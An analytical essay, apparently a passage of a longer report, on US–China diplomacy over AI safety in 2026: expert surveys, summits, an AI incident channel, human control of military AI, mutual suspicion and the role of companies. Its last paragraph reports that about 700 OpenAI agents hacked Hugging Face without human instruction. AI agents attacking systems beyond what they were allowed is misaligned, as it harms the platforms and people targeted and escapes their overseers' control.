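In 2026, Kimmel surveyed 13 people with experience of talking to China: seven former American officials and six people from unofficial AI safety work. They rated 12 subjects for official talks on how valuable each was and how likely it was to produce progress. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful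 about nearly every subject. The sample is too small to represent either profession, and most of the respondents were Kimmel's contacts. The difference is still plausible, because the former officials had watched earlier agreements with China fail, while most unofficial talks end before anyone has to carry out their recommendations.

### Washington changes its mind

After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in discussing AI safety with Beijing and concentrated on restricting exports of advanced chips. Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

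On 24 April 2026, a Treasury official said that Trump and Xi would discuss AI safety and threats from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and hackers, when they met in Beijing. After the summit of 13–15 May, China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to set up an official dialogue. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, notes that the Chinese announcement gave no agenda. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks.

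The US–China dialogue on AI took about 18 weeks to set up. In the meantime, Washington showed little interest in wider efforts. It sent only working-level staff to a UN dialogue on AI that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, and its speaker emphasised economic growth and the spread of AI. On 20 September, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said that the US–China dialogue now existed and might next meet in about two months. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent had also proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security.

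Xi then visited Washington for three days. On 26 September the governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Earlier lines of communication had failed in crises. American officials could not reach Chinese officials after US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military did not put through a call from the US defence secretary. An AI channel would at least need named contacts and an agreed definition of an incident.

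Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed on minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without defining it. They had agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the two governments had no shared definition of the new term, even though their experts had spent years on glossaries.

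The next day Bessent announced a seemingly bigger step, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second version might not cover a drone choosing a single target, which the first would. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the meeting. On 28 November Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

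### Alarm or groundwork?

Alarm about new models explains the timing of the change in the US position better than unofficial talks do. Experts from the two countries kept meeting throughout 2025, but the administration remained uninterested. Its position changed after reports about Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* attributes much of the change to the model. Its author had taken part in unofficial talks and could easily have credited them instead, which makes the judgement more persuasive.

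Washington had another reason to talk. If China soon had models like Mythos, restricting American companies alone would not keep those models' abilities from criminals. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that Chinese models were six to twelve months behind Mythos, and an American government evaluation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the best American models.

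The unofficial talks may have had more effect on the agenda. The Venice signatories had called for incident reporting in 2024, and American experts had proposed it to Chinese colleagues in other private talks. On 12 May 2026 Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS publicly suggested communication mechanisms for AI-related incidents. The governments announced such a channel four months later. But diplomats have been setting up hotlines since the 1960s and could have come up with this one without the unofficial talks.

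The London statement matches Bessent's concern with non-state actors even more closely. But the scientists met only five days before the Treasury official spoke, which left little time to persuade anyone. They also wrote that AI could now find flaws in every major operating system and browser, so they and the officials were probably reacting to the same models.

Scientists influenced the Chinese discussion in at least one visible way. On the first day of the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, published an essay on the risks of AI. It cited Mythos and the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. But the report was an official international project, so the citation is better evidence of the influence of scientific advice than of track-two dialogue.

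Participants make larger claims about the talks. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, told NPR that several unofficial talks in China in summer 2026 were "very substantive" and that both sides felt a shared vulnerability. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who took part in the military AI talks, thought that Chinese participants had become more willing to discuss AI even where China was behind. Brookings recorded similar worries about hacking and biology from R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in such talks. All three can report what people said during the talks, but they offer less evidence of what officials did afterwards.

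Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue on economics and AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, is more sceptical. He told NPR a week before the September summit that the situation called for leadership, "and what we're seeing is a vacuum". He said unofficial talks could buy time and prepare for official ones, but could not fill that vacuum. The record supports him, since a dozen unofficial series did not get the governments to resume official talks in the two years after Geneva. The governments had begun to return to talks by September, but the presidents' announcements left most of the substance undecided.

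### Each side suspects the other

Many Chinese experts suspect that American talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Some argue, according to Geopolitechs, that Washington seeks rules when its lead is small and relies on pressure when it is large. Others ask why a country without a federal AI law should lead the discussion. The weapons scientist Zhu Guangya made a similar argument about the test ban treaty in 1963.

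Washington has given Chinese experts grounds for suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new limits to strain the improved relationship. Chinese experts also worry that a later Congress or president will abandon any deal, and that a bilateral arrangement would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries.

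Verification adds to the problem because thoroughly checking a promise about a model may require access to its code, training data or internal settings. Chinese experts fear that inspectors would pass what they learned to American intelligence, but without that access neither country can easily tell whether the other is keeping its word. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone.

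Americans fear that cooperation will help a rival catch up. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. China called the charge groundless. Kimmel describes critics who think Beijing uses long talks to delay action and look responsible while giving up very little. He considers these points fair but thinks the two countries can still cooperate on shared dangers.

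Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials defend the talks because they would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing may not find that reassuring. American veterans of the nuclear dialogue had valued those talks for much the same reason.

Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua CISS, thinks an incident channel could work despite these suspicions, because the two countries need only accept that they are both vulnerable. That is probably enough to set one up, but during a real incident each government would still have to decide whether the other was telling the truth about what its AI had done.

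### Companies instead of academicians

During the Cold War, governments owned the weapons, and the scientists who discussed them mostly worked for universities, academies or state laboratories. Today companies build the most capable AI and are the first to learn what it can do. They also earn money from it and compete with one another.

AI developers' commercial interests affect how rivals hear their warnings. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous and that the United States should keep restricting chip sales. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" and that the state-run *Global Times* called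 the essay a Cold War playbook. Amodei may have been sincere, but his company would benefit if its Chinese competitors fell behind. The American physicists who argued against missile defence in the 1960s had no comparable commercial interest.

Gardels concludes that only "disinterested scientists" with inside knowledge can balance the companies. Scientists with both qualities are hard to find. In May 2026 only Anthropic's researchers, a few partners and some vetted security specialists had access to Mythos, so most independent professors could not examine the model that had alarmed governments. IDAIS also has some links to industry, since Zhang once ran Baidu and some company representatives signed the Beijing statement.

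A chief executive who is persuaded can delay a model or order more tests, whereas the academicians had to find an official who would change policy. But a company that does this alone may lose customers to a competitor, which is why the London signatories wanted legal rules.

The official channel also depends on AI companies to report incidents. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions from a person. If a similar attack hit a Chinese hospital or bank, the US government could warn China only after OpenAI had noticed the attack and reported it to US officials. Yet Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, and his interviewers Lim and Kok say the private sector is missing from the plan.
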